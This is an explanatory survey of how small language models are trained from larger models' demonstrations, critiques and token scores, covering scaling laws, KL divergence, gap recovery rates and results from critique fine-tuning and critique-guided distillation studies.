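# Small language models trained on larger models' critiques, and what they show about scale

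## What is being compared: model size, teachers, students and critiques

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, with the help of another, usually larger model, the teacher. In its basic form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them. In a newer family of methods, the student learns from judgements of answers, often its own. These judgements can be a written critique, a ranking of two attempts, or a score for every word or part of a word. The practical motive is that smaller models need less computing power to run. Chaganti (2026), in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters to summarise and label news articles. The student took about 0.8 seconds per article, while its 8-billion-parameter teacher took 39 seconds.

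This work also has a scientific motive. If a small model can match a large model's results once it gets good enough correction, then ability depends less on size than the history of the field suggests. The answer depends partly on the evidence and partly on what is being compared.

### Language models and their size

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, the computer draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model calculates the probabilities using numbers called parameters, which are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. A model's size is its number of parameters, so an "8B" model has eight billion.

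The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, adjusts the parameters to predict a vast body of text. Its yardstick is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. Loss falls in a remarkably regular way as models, datasets and computing budgets grow, and Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, discuss the formula that researchers most often fit to it:

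L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that remains however large N and D become. The other constants come from fitting the formula to experimental results. The middle term shrinks only with more parameters and the last only with more data, so if a model is limited mainly by one, increasing the other helps little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the exponents for language models tend to be small. With an exponent of 0.1, for instance, ten times the parameters would leave 79% of the middle term in place.

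Nobody has settled why the curves take this shape. Barkeshli and colleagues got the same kind of curve from models trained on random walks over a graph with no similar regularity. That result weakens a popular explanation, which traces the curves to similar regularities in language, such as the way word frequencies fall off. They also found that the two-variable formula often fits worse than separate curves for N and D. The formula is best treated as a summary of experiments in which the training recipe stayed the same.

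Models with the same parameter count can perform differently if they were trained differently. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that the 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B base models perform roughly as well as the previous generation's 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B models, respectively. One generation of better data and training had about the same effect as doubling model size, before any teacher was involved.

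### Training after pre-training

The simplest way to train a model further is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes each token of a supplied target text more probable given the tokens before it. If a teacher wrote the targets, they are demonstrations and the procedure is a form of distillation. In a richer form, the student learns to match the teacher's whole distribution at each position, which includes the probability the teacher gave each alternative token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that demonstrations require only the teacher's text, while the richer form requires its probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models do not always provide those.

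Reinforcement learning starts from the student's own attempts and raises the probability of the ones that earn a high reward. An outcome reward depends only on the result. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement-learning system for mathematical reasoning, assigns +1 if the final answer matches the reference and −1 otherwise. This rule needs no teacher, but if the student never succeeds, there are no correct attempts to reinforce.

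The methods also differ in whose text the student trains on. On-policy data are answers written by the student in its current state. Everything else is off-policy, including a teacher's demonstrations and the student's own answers from an earlier stage of training. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an American AI company, explains that a student trained on off-policy data practises only in situations that the teacher gets into. Once the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from text unlike what it trained on, and its errors compound. The post compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will rarely reach, and reinforcement learning to playing one's own games and hearing only who won. On-policy distillation tries to combine the two approaches by having the teacher score each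 token that the student writes.

### Measuring the distance between two models

Training a student to match a teacher's probabilities requires some measure of how far apart two distributions are. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the possible next tokens v, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, give it as

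KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log [P(v) / Q(v)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree exactly. It is not symmetric, because it weights the log ratios by the first distribution's probabilities. Forward KL puts the teacher first and reverse KL puts the student first. Suppose only two tokens could come next, "tea" and "coffee". The teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, while the student gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1. With natural logarithms, forward KL is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Reverse KL is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

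| Teacher (tea, coffee) | Student (tea, coffee) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

In the top row, the student gives low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, and forward KL is larger. If the student's probability for "coffee" approached zero, forward KL would grow without limit, while reverse KL would level off near 0.69. In the bottom row, the student puts half its probability on a token that is unlikely under the teacher, and reverse KL is larger. The choice between them matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Forward KL then favours a student that covers everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL favours one that concentrates on outputs that are likely under the teacher, even if it misses others.

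### One wrong answer and five kinds of feedback

For example, a student asked to solve 7 + 3 × 4 might write "7 + 3 = 10, and 10 × 4 = 40." The right answer is 19. The student's solution could receive any of the following responses.

| Feedback | What the student gets |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | "3 × 4 = 12, and 7 + 12 = 19." |
| Critique | "Both calculations are correct, but multiplication comes before addition, so 3 × 4 should have been the first step." |
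| Ranking | This answer is worse than "3 × 4 = 12, and 7 + 12 = 20." |
| Token scores | Strongly negative for the "=" after "7 + 3"; near zero for most other tokens, including "40" |
| Outcome reward | "Wrong." |

Telling the student only that its answer is wrong gives it the least information. Thinking Machines discuss a similar sum, to which the student answers 21. The student learns to avoid that attempt, but can't tell whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake. Such a reward provides a fixed amount of information however long the attempt is, while token scores provide more as the number of tokens grows.

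A ranking gives the student little more information, and it is only relative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training from preferences, defines the chosen answer as the one preferred over the alternatives, and the chosen answer in its example is wrong. The student can compare both texts, but the ranking doesn't identify which differences led to the preference. Rankings are useful because a critic can rank two essays or summaries even when no automatic check for correctness exists.

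A demonstration shows every step to the right answer. It is the same whatever mistake the student made, so a student that confused the order of operations gets the same help as one that cannot add.

Only the critique describes the mistake and gives a rule that applies to other problems. It doesn't have to include the answer. But because it is a comment on an answer, a student may learn to repeat the rule and still break it, so the training procedure has to turn the critique into better answers. The critique can also be wrong even when it is fluent.

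Token scores locate a mistake without explaining it. Thinking Machines give a real example, in which a 4B student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. Its 235B teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misguided phrases. It gave no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier text. Song and Zheng note that when the teacher scores only the token the student chose, a low score does not identify what to write instead. If the student gives a better token almost no probability, the scores do very little directly to make that token more likely.

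### Three comparisons

Suppose a student scores 20 on a test. A copy trained on the teacher's answers scores 40, and another trained on the teacher's critiques scores 50. The teacher scores 60.

The student trained on critiques scores 30 points higher than it did before training, which shows that the training had an effect. It scores 10 points higher than the copy trained on answers, which shows that critiques were the better teaching material, provided that both copies saw the same problems and used similar amounts of computation. It still scores 10 points lower than the teacher. The first two comparisons vary the training but not the size of the model, so even a large gain on them can't establish that the small model is a substitute for the large one.

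In Qwen3, for example, one of the smaller models scored 55.0 on AIME'24 after training on teachers' outputs. Adding reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6, while adding on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4. AIME'24 has only 30 competition problems, so a difference of a few points may be luck. The distilled model led the student trained only on teachers' outputs by 19 points, but it also had an extra stage of training, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The two teachers scored 81.4 and 85.7.

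Comparing a student with "the teacher used directly" depends on whether the teacher writes out long reasoning before it answers. Qwen3-235B-A22B scores 85.7 with that mode on and 40.1 with it off, so a student at 74.4 is either about 11 points behind its teacher or about 34 points ahead.

A teacher with a higher average score may still do worse than its student on some problems. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) samples eight answers per training problem from both models before distillation and sorts the problems by which model succeeds more often. It gives no priority to problems on which the student already does better. A teacher's score is also an unreliable guide to how well it teaches. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5B student under a 7B teacher that scored slightly higher, and the student got worse.

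### The gap recovery rate

Tests differ in difficulty and scale, so researchers often express a student's gain as a share of the distance it had to cover. Li and colleagues call this the gap recovery rate:

(student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

If a student's score rises from 20 to 50 and its teacher scores 60, the student has closed 30 points of the original 40-point gap, or 75%. At 100% the student matches the teacher, and above 100% it scores higher.

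The ratio is easy to misread because it depends on the teacher's score as well as the student's. In the Qwen3 example, measured from 55.0, the same student recovered 73% of the gap to one teacher and 63% of the gap to the other. When teacher and student start close together, the denominator is so small that minor changes in score can shift the ratio widely. A rise from 20 to 23 under a teacher at 22 is a recovery of 150%, and may be noise. Chaganti flags such cases and reports the plain differences alongside the ratios. Chaganti also found that one student's recovery ranged from 12% to 92% depending on which quality of its summaries the judges marked, with faithfulness to the article lowest and appropriate length highest. Averaging those two figures would have been misleading, since an invented fact does more harm than an extra sentence.

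Some papers use variants of this measure. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a student on a single mathematics problem and report that it recovered 69% of the gap to its teacher, but 87% of the gain that the same method achieved with the full dataset. The student and teacher were the same size, so neither number measures the effect of model size. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) instead reports the share of the gap remaining at the student's best point in training, which is more favorable to the student than using the final point.

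*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, used an older, related measure called "performance gap recovered". In that study the student was the stronger model. A result of 0% means the student scored the same as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it scored the same as the strong model trained on correct labels. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half of that gap on language tasks. This means it outperformed its teacher, whereas the same percentage would leave a student well short of its teacher if 100% were the teacher's score.

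### What "smaller" means

A dense model uses all its parameters to compute every token. In many layers of a mixture-of-experts model, a small router picks a few of several parallel blocks, called experts, to process each token. The model therefore has two sizes, its total parameters and the active parameters it uses for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token. It needs as much computation per token as a 13B dense model, but the machine must hold all 47 billion parameters in memory.

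Which model counts as the small one can depend on which of the two sizes is used. The figures below are from the Qwen3 report, *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the model card for *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 32B | 32B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B | 3.3B |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 22B |
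| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 13B |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B |

Among the Qwen3 models, Qwen3-30B-A3B is a student and Qwen3-32B is a teacher. The student has about 5% fewer total parameters than the teacher and just over a tenth as many active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is larger than Qwen3-235B-A22B by one of these measures and smaller by the other.

Neither total nor active parameter count is enough to describe the size of a mixture-of-experts model. The Qwen team found that its mixture-of-experts base models performed about as well as its dense ones while using a fifth as many active parameters, so active size alone understates their capability. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) fits a formula for loss with total size, active size and data as separate variables. For closed models, these sizes are often unpublished, and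 the Qwen3 report leaves the parameter counts of OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro blank. When such a model is the teacher, it may be safe to guess that it is larger than the student, but nobody outside the company can work out by how much.

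## Training a small model to write critiques

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) used GPT-4o, a closed model of unpublished size, to critique 50,000 answers, mostly to mathematics questions. They then trained 7B models to write the same critiques. When tested on ordinary problems, without being asked for critiques, these models solved more than models trained on GPT-4o's own answers.

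### How the training works

Each training example consists of a question x, an answer y that may be wrong, and a critique c. The researchers took x and y from an existing collection. They prompted GPT-4o to explain briefly whether the answer was correct and to end with a verdict of right or wrong. They then gave the student x and y together as input and used supervised fine-tuning to make the critique more probable. This maximises

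log P(c | x, y) = Σ log P(c_t | x, y, c_<t)

Here c_t is the critique's t-th token and c_<t stands for the tokens before it. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers would maximise log P(y | x) instead.

One answer explains what mitosis, a form of cell division, does for an organism, but also claims that it produces eggs and sperm. The student trains on GPT-4o's critique, which accepts most of the answer, points out that eggs and sperm come from a different process, meiosis, and concludes that the answer is wrong.

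Training on critiques improves problem-solving even though the objective doesn't reward the student for writing solutions. The answer y appears only as input during training, while at test time the student has to produce an answer from x alone. The content of the critiques may partly explain the improvement. A critic usually has to work out part of the problem to find the mistake, so a critique often contains correct steps and sometimes a whole corrected calculation. The student also uses the same parameters to judge answers and to write them, so practice at one can change the other.

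In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a spillover in a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs programs to complete a task. Without a teacher, Qwen3.5-4B attempted a task, wrote an explanation of what had gone right or wrong, and trained only on the explanation. After ten updates, it gave higher probability than before to 32% of the correct steps in a fixed set of old attempts, but to only 21% of the incorrect ones, although it had not been trained to produce any of these steps. Light and colleagues hypothesize that learning to predict an explanation also changes how the model represents the attempt, and that the model relies on the same representations when it next acts.

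### Critiques against answers

The questions came from WebInstruct, a collection from educational and quiz websites. Other language models had extracted and tidied up the answers, but nobody had checked them, and GPT-4o judged only about 56% of the sample correct. The three students were base models, which had pre-training but no instruction training. Wang, Yue and Chen compared critique fine-tuning with three controls, each using 50,000 examples. In the first, the students were trained to reproduce the original answers; in the second, only answers that GPT-4o had judged correct; and in the third, new answers that GPT-4o had written. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school to competition problems.

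| Training text | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Answers GPT-4o wrote | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Critiques GPT-4o wrote | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques produced the highest scores for all three students. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.3 points, to 6.7 points above that of the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers. Training Qwen2.5-7B on GPT-4o's answers slightly lowered its score, while training it on critiques put it 10.4 points above the best control. On a broader set of seven tests, the student averaged 48.1, below the 51.7 of its teacher, GPT-4o.

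About two-fifths of the 6.7-point margin comes from a single benchmark, Minerva-Math, on which the student trained on critiques scored 42.3 and the one trained on GPT-4o's answers scored 25.7. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the two scored within a point of each other. For each student, the researchers reported the saved version that scored best on 500 problems from MATH, one of the six benchmarks. This inflates the scores somewhat, although they did the same for the controls.

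### Changing the answers, the length and the critic

Students that imitated WebInstruct's answers averaged 35.1, while students that imitated the cleaner answers in another collection, NuminaMath, averaged 47.3. Training on critiques reversed the order, with WebInstruct students averaging 57.1 and NuminaMath students 53.2. Wang, Yue and Chen take this to mean that a student can learn from mistakes in the data as long as the target text identifies them. WebInstruct also covers a broader range of topics, which may account for part of the difference.

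The student can learn from critiques of wrong answers it didn't write. When GPT-4o criticised answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the student model, the trained student averaged 55.1, two points lower than when the answers came from WebInstruct. About three-quarters of that difference came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math.

Critiques tend to be longer than answers, so the students might simply have benefited from more text. Wang, Yue and Chen tested this by selecting critiques about as long as the answers in the controls. The average score fell from 57.1 to 55.2, which was still 4.8 points higher than after training on GPT-4o's answers, so length explains less than half of the advantage.

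The critic's ability matters more. With critiques from the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the student averaged 52.0 instead of 57.1. This is still slightly better than the 50.4 it reached by copying answers from the full GPT-4o, a stronger model. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) likewise found that a student did better with critiques from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, than with its own.

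Wang, Yue and Chen read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%. One critique was of a solution to a quadratic equation that simplified a square root incorrectly. GPT-4o pointed out that the numbers didn't match, but then made up an extra factor to connect them and declared the answer correct. The student model improved even though its training data included flawed critiques like this one.

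Practice at writing critiques made the student better at solving problems, but it did not make the student a reliable judge of its own work. When the student checked its solutions and tried again if it found a fault, its score on MATH fell from 78.8 to 77.9 or 77.2, depending on the procedure. It missed errors and rejected correct solutions. In one case, it correctly calculated that four bowls and four glasses make 16 pairings, then marked that answer wrong.

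### The failure on Llama

In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compared critique fine-tuning with their own method, which trains the student to revise answers. They got much weaker results from critique fine-tuning with Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. This student had already been through instruction training and averaged 41.3 on five mathematics benchmarks at the start. Critiques from Llama 3.3-70B raised that to 41.5, and the GPT-4o critiques from the original study raised it to 43.5. Training the student to copy the 70B model's answers gave 43.7, so here critiques had no advantage over demonstrations in mathematics. On three tests of broader knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4o's critiques raised the student's score from 29.9 to 36.4, while copying raised it to 31.9.

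Critique fine-tuning seriously damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output, fell from 76.9 to 55.6.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute this to format drift, in which the student starts to write everything in the form of its training targets. In their example, the trained student answered a true-or-false question about whether a certain graph exists with a step-by-step analysis ending in "Conclusion: right", instead of the required "True" or "False". An automatic checker may mark such an answer wrong even if the student has solved the problem. In this example, though, the student also made up a false definition of the graph property, so format was not the only problem.

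The original study found no such damage. After critique fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's strict IFEval score rose from 26.6% to 33.5%, slightly above all three controls. The two results probably differ largely because the models started with different abilities. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that followed only about a quarter of the instructions before fine-tuning, so it had little instruction-following ability to lose, while Llama 3.1-8B Instruct had already been trained extensively to answer in the requested form.

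The amount of training may matter too. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 1 millionth to 5 millionths lowered the critique-trained student's average score on six tests from 39.3 to 30.1. Their own method lost only 2.6 points. Wang, Yue and Chen had used the higher rate successfully, but with half as many examples and batches eight times as large, so their student received about 100 updates, compared with about 1,560 in the Llama experiment. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute the drop to the training objective, not the settings. Their results show that training on critiques is fragile, but they don't separate the effect of the objective from that of the number of updates.

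Another possible explanation is that critique fine-tuning works only if the student already reasons well. A student that cannot follow the argument in a critique may learn little beyond its style. This fits the strong results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but starting test scores alone don't support it. DeepSeek-Math-7B started well below Llama on both MATH and GSM8K, yet it gained 7.2 points on average. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also tried critique fine-tuning on Mixtral-8x7B Instruct, which is weaker than Llama at mathematics, and its average rose from 26.2 to 28.2. The choice of questions also changed the outcome for the same Llama student. Its score rose from 41.3 to 45.5 when it was trained on critiques of answers to MetaMathQA, a purely mathematical collection, compared with 43.4 for the copy trained on the teacher's answers. If there is a threshold, it seems to depend more on how much relevant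 material the student saw in pre-training, and how closely the critiques match that material, than on the student's starting score.

### One problem and 600 critiques

If critiques mostly bring out ability a model already has, a few of them might be enough to train it. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained on critiques of solutions to just one problem, which was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Ten models each wrote ten solutions, and seven commercial models criticised every solution. After filtering, the researchers kept 600 critiques.

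As a control, they trained the same students on 600 correct solutions to that problem. They also compared their results with those of an earlier study that used reinforcement learning on one problem. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks, a slightly different set from before. The figures in brackets come from a stricter re-evaluation of the untrained models.

| Student | Before training | 600 correct solutions | Reinforcement learning | 600 critiques |
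|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 (25.0) | 18.5 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 (32.2) | 22.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | not reported | 36.0 |

Training on critiques improved every student model, while training on correct solutions to one problem made them all worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 14.9 points from critiques, or 10.0 over the stricter baseline, so about a third of the apparent improvement depends on how the untrained model is tested. The critique training took about 5 GPU hours, compared with more than 120 for reinforcement learning.

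The student's average fell from 42.2 to about 38 when all 100 solutions came from one model instead of ten. The problem's difficulty also mattered. The sail problem, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about half the time, worked better than two easier problems (37.9 and 38.7) and a much harder one (36.3). A mix of right and wrong solutions gives the critics both good and bad steps to discuss. Combining critiques of all four problems gave 40.1, less than the sail problem alone.

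The critiques did not have to be right. The example critique that Wang, Nie and colleagues print approves a solution that gives the cube root of 2,048 as 12, when it is about 12.7. To confirm the result, the critic substitutes 12 back into the formula and reports a pressure of 32 pounds, but the formula gives 27.

### Mixing critiques with ordinary practice

In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a student to critique code without giving it any critiques to imitate. The student received a programming problem and a proposed solution, and reasoned about whether the solution worked. The reward depended only on its verdict, and was 1 if the verdict agreed with the result of running the program on test cases and 0 otherwise. The proposed solutions came from a model with more parameters than the student but a lower success rate on these problems, so the student had no stronger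 teacher to copy.

The researchers replaced part of an ordinary reinforcement-learning dataset with these judging tasks and kept the total number of examples the same. Qwen3-4B averaged 44.8 on coding benchmarks before training.

| Share of judging tasks | Average after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45.7 |
| 20% | 47.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 |
| 100% | 44.5 |

When judging tasks made up 20% of the training tasks, the student scored 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B gained 1.7 points. These gains are modest, and part of the advantage comes from LiveCodeBench, which the researchers also used to choose which version of each student to report. On four logic tasks unrelated to code, the gain was larger, from 48.8 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 52.8 with judging tasks added. A student trained only on judging tasks ended up slightly worse than it began. Ruan and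 colleagues suspect that it got used to judging solutions and lost practice at writing them, which resembles the format drift on Llama.

In the original study, the student did best when trained only on critiques. Adding 50,000 ordinary mathematics solutions lowered its average score from 57.1 to 54.8, but those solutions were weaker training material, since a student trained only on them scored 49.7. In *Critique-Coder*, the ordinary practice consisted of the student's own attempts at the task it would later be tested on, and the student was already a fully trained reasoning model, so it had more existing ability to lose.

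*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares critiques with corrections more directly than the other studies do. Four student models attempted tasks in a simulated online shop (WebShop) and in simulated customer service (τ²-Bench). The critic, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every step and wrote both a critique and a corrected action for each wrong one. One copy of each student then trained on the critiques and another on the corrections, and both were shown the same mistakes. The study also kept some ordinary practice by training both copies lightly on the steps the student had got right. A fixed message marked when the student should write an explanation, which kept the critiques separate from ordinary steps in the training data.

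The copy trained on critiques did better in all eight combinations of student and task, by 5.0 points on average. The largest lead was 17.7 points, for the 4B Nemotron model in the online shop, and the other seven ranged from 1.5 to 5.6. This shows that an explanation of a mistake can be more useful for training than the action that should have replaced it.

### New skill, or skill the model already had

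Wang, Nie and colleagues describe their method as unleashing potential left over from pre-training, and their results strongly support this for the Qwen models. Critiques of one problem about wind pressure contain almost no mathematics useful for an olympiad problem. Yet on five benchmarks that both critique fine-tuning studies used, training on the 600 critiques brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an average of 47.7, while training on the original study's 50,000 brought it to 50.2. The comparison is rough because the studies used different critics, but tens of thousands of extra problems seem to have added only a few points.

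Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 6 of 120 questions correctly on a logic test about ambiguous pronouns. It answered 29 correctly after training on critiques of one such problem, and 34 after training on critiques of a problem about calculating times and dates, so the subject of the critiques can't have mattered much. Wang, Nie and colleagues also cite experiments in which random or incorrect rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math models but not Llama or OLMo models. A large gain in a Qwen2.5-Math model is therefore poor evidence that the teacher model taught it anything. The researchers also report mixed results on models that already reasoned strongly, as one would expect if earlier training had brought out the same ability.

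This account doesn't explain why the quality of the critiques matters. If they only activated a habit of careful reasoning that the model already had, their quality should hardly matter, but replacing GPT-4o with its smaller version as critic lowered performance by 5.1 points. Zeng and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed the information given to the critic. Their critic normally had access to the reference actions and grading criteria for each training task, which the student never saw. In a version of the method that trained on critiques and corrections together, hiding this information from the critic lowered the students' success on new customer-service tasks by 7.5 points on average, so the students had evidently learned something from the content of the feedback. When the critic had this information, it did not need to be larger than the student. Gemma 4 31B improved by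 4.3 points in customer service after training on its own critiques and corrections.

Light and colleagues make the boldest claim of new skill. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on single programming tasks that it had failed in all 64 attempts. By explaining its failures and training on the explanations, the model reached success rates of 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. Reinforcement learning gains nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so even these low rates are an improvement. But the training may have made rare successes more common rather than taught the model a new skill, because 64 failures don't show that a task was beyond its ability. A model with a true success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, and one with a rate of 3.29% about 12% of the time.

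When critiques bring out ability a model already has, the size of the gain depends on what the model learned in pre-training, which parameter count predicts poorly. With the same 600 critiques, the 1.5B Qwen model gained 7.8 points even when measured from its stricter baseline, while the Llama model with twice as many parameters gained 4.2. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B had a final score six points below that of the 7B model specialised in mathematics.

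## Training a small model to revise its answers from critiques

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues proposed critique-guided distillation (CGD) as an alternative to critique fine-tuning. During training, the student reads a critique and learns to write a better answer. After training, it gets only the question and answers it in one go. Because the target text in training is always an answer, CGD avoids the format drift that critique fine-tuning caused in Llama. The student's score for following instructions fell only from 76.9 to 76.1.

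### The four steps

1. The student answers a question x with a first attempt, y′.
2. The teacher reads both and writes a critique, c.
3. The teacher reads all three and writes a refined answer, ŷ.
4. The student trains to write ŷ when it sees x, y′ and c. This maximises log P(ŷ | x, y′, c).

The first three steps produce the whole dataset before training begins, so the critiques address the student's initial mistakes and don't change as it improves.

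In one training example, the student has to find the mass of nitride ions that contain a total of 2.408 × 10²⁴ electrons. It divides by 7, the number of electrons in a nitrogen atom, and gets 80.33 grams. In its critique, the teacher explains that a nitride ion has gained three electrons, so the student should have divided by 10, and redoes the calculation to get 5.605 grams. The refined answer sets out the same calculation in numbered steps. In the fourth step of the training method, the student trains on this refined answer, with the question, its own attempt and the critique as input.

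The critique gives the full answer, although the prompt told the teacher not to. The refined answer repeats a slightly wrong figure from the critique. The correct figure is 5.601 grams. The student's attempt had a second mistake that the critique doesn't mention. Dividing by 7 should have led to about 8 grams, not 80.

### How far the student remains from its teacher

The main experiment used 100,000 WebInstruct questions, with Llama 3.1-8B Instruct as the student and Llama 3.3-70B Instruct as the teacher. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and three tests of broader knowledge and reasoning.

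| Model | Mathematics | Broader reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 41.3 | 29.9 |
| Student after critique fine-tuning | 41.5 | 32.4 |
| Student after copying the teacher's answers | 43.7 | 31.9 |
| Student after CGD | 46.9 | 36.7 |
| Teacher | 66.3 | 54.0 |

CGD was the best of the three training methods, but it left the student 19.4 points behind its teacher in mathematics and 17.3 points behind on the broader tests. It closed 22% of the gap in mathematics, compared with 10% for copying. All the students trained on the same number of examples, but CGD required two texts from the teacher for each question, while copying required one.

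About three-fifths of CGD's 3.2-point lead in mathematics over copying comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The CGD student solved 37.5% of them and the copying student solved 27.5%, a difference of four problems.

Results with other students were mostly similar. S1.1-3B, trained under a 32B teacher from the same family, rose from 39.7 to 46.1 in mathematics with CGD, compared with 41.7 after copying. (Kapusuzoglu and colleagues give its starting average as 35.4, but the five scores average 39.7.) The teacher averaged 78.9, so CGD closed only 16% of the gap. On the broader tests, copying did just as well as CGD.

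With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student and the same 32B teacher, CGD averaged 49.0 on a slightly different set of mathematics tests. The individual scores for critique fine-tuning average 42.2, although the published average is 46.9. Critique fine-tuning reached 48.9 with GPT-4o as the critic, so CGD's advantage is larger when the critic is weaker.

The Llama student benefited little from a teacher with higher scores. The 32B teacher scored 12.6 points higher in mathematics than the 70B one, but its student scored only 1.1 points higher, at 48.0.

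### Whether the critique has to be relevant

To check whether the refined answers alone had produced these gains, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained three copies of the Llama student on about 10,000 problems, keeping the first attempts and refined answers identical and varying only the critique. One copy was given the real critique, the second a fixed sentence saying that the answer was incorrect and asking for a correction, and the third a critique of a different problem.

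| Critique seen in training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.6 | 22.5 | 3.3 |
| Relevant critique | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Fixed sentence | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| Critique of another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

Relevant critiques worked best, so the student uses their content. But the fixed sentence still produced about 70% of the improvement on MATH-500 and about half on the two harder tests, so much of the benefit must come from the refined answers. Training with critiques of other problems left the student below its starting score on AMC23. The differences on AMC23 and AIME24 amount to a few problems, though each figure is an average over three training runs.

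### What has to carry over

In use, the student has neither the first attempt nor the critique that it was given in training. The training objective doesn't directly reward better answers without them, so any improvement has to come through the parameters shared between revising an answer and answering from scratch.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) connects this problem, which predates language models, to research on the "imitation gap". The gap arises when a system learns to imitate an expert who has more information, then has to act without that information. For example, someone who copies a driver who has a map may learn the turns on one route without learning how to choose them.

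Kapusuzoglu and colleagues suggest two things that could carry over. The student may learn to notice the features of a question that tend to cause mistakes, because noticing them helps it apply critiques. In the chemistry example, it would learn that an ion's charge changes its number of electrons. It may also learn to work more carefully in general.

The evidence for the second is clearer. On AIME24, the Llama student's solutions grew from 477 to 2,110 words on average, and it solved five of the 30 problems on its first try instead of one. With 32 tries at each problem, its success rate was 37.8%, compared with 36.7% before training. The training seems to have made the student more likely to solve problems it could already solve occasionally. But the habit may not come from the critiques, because a student that only copies the teacher's long answers could pick it up too.

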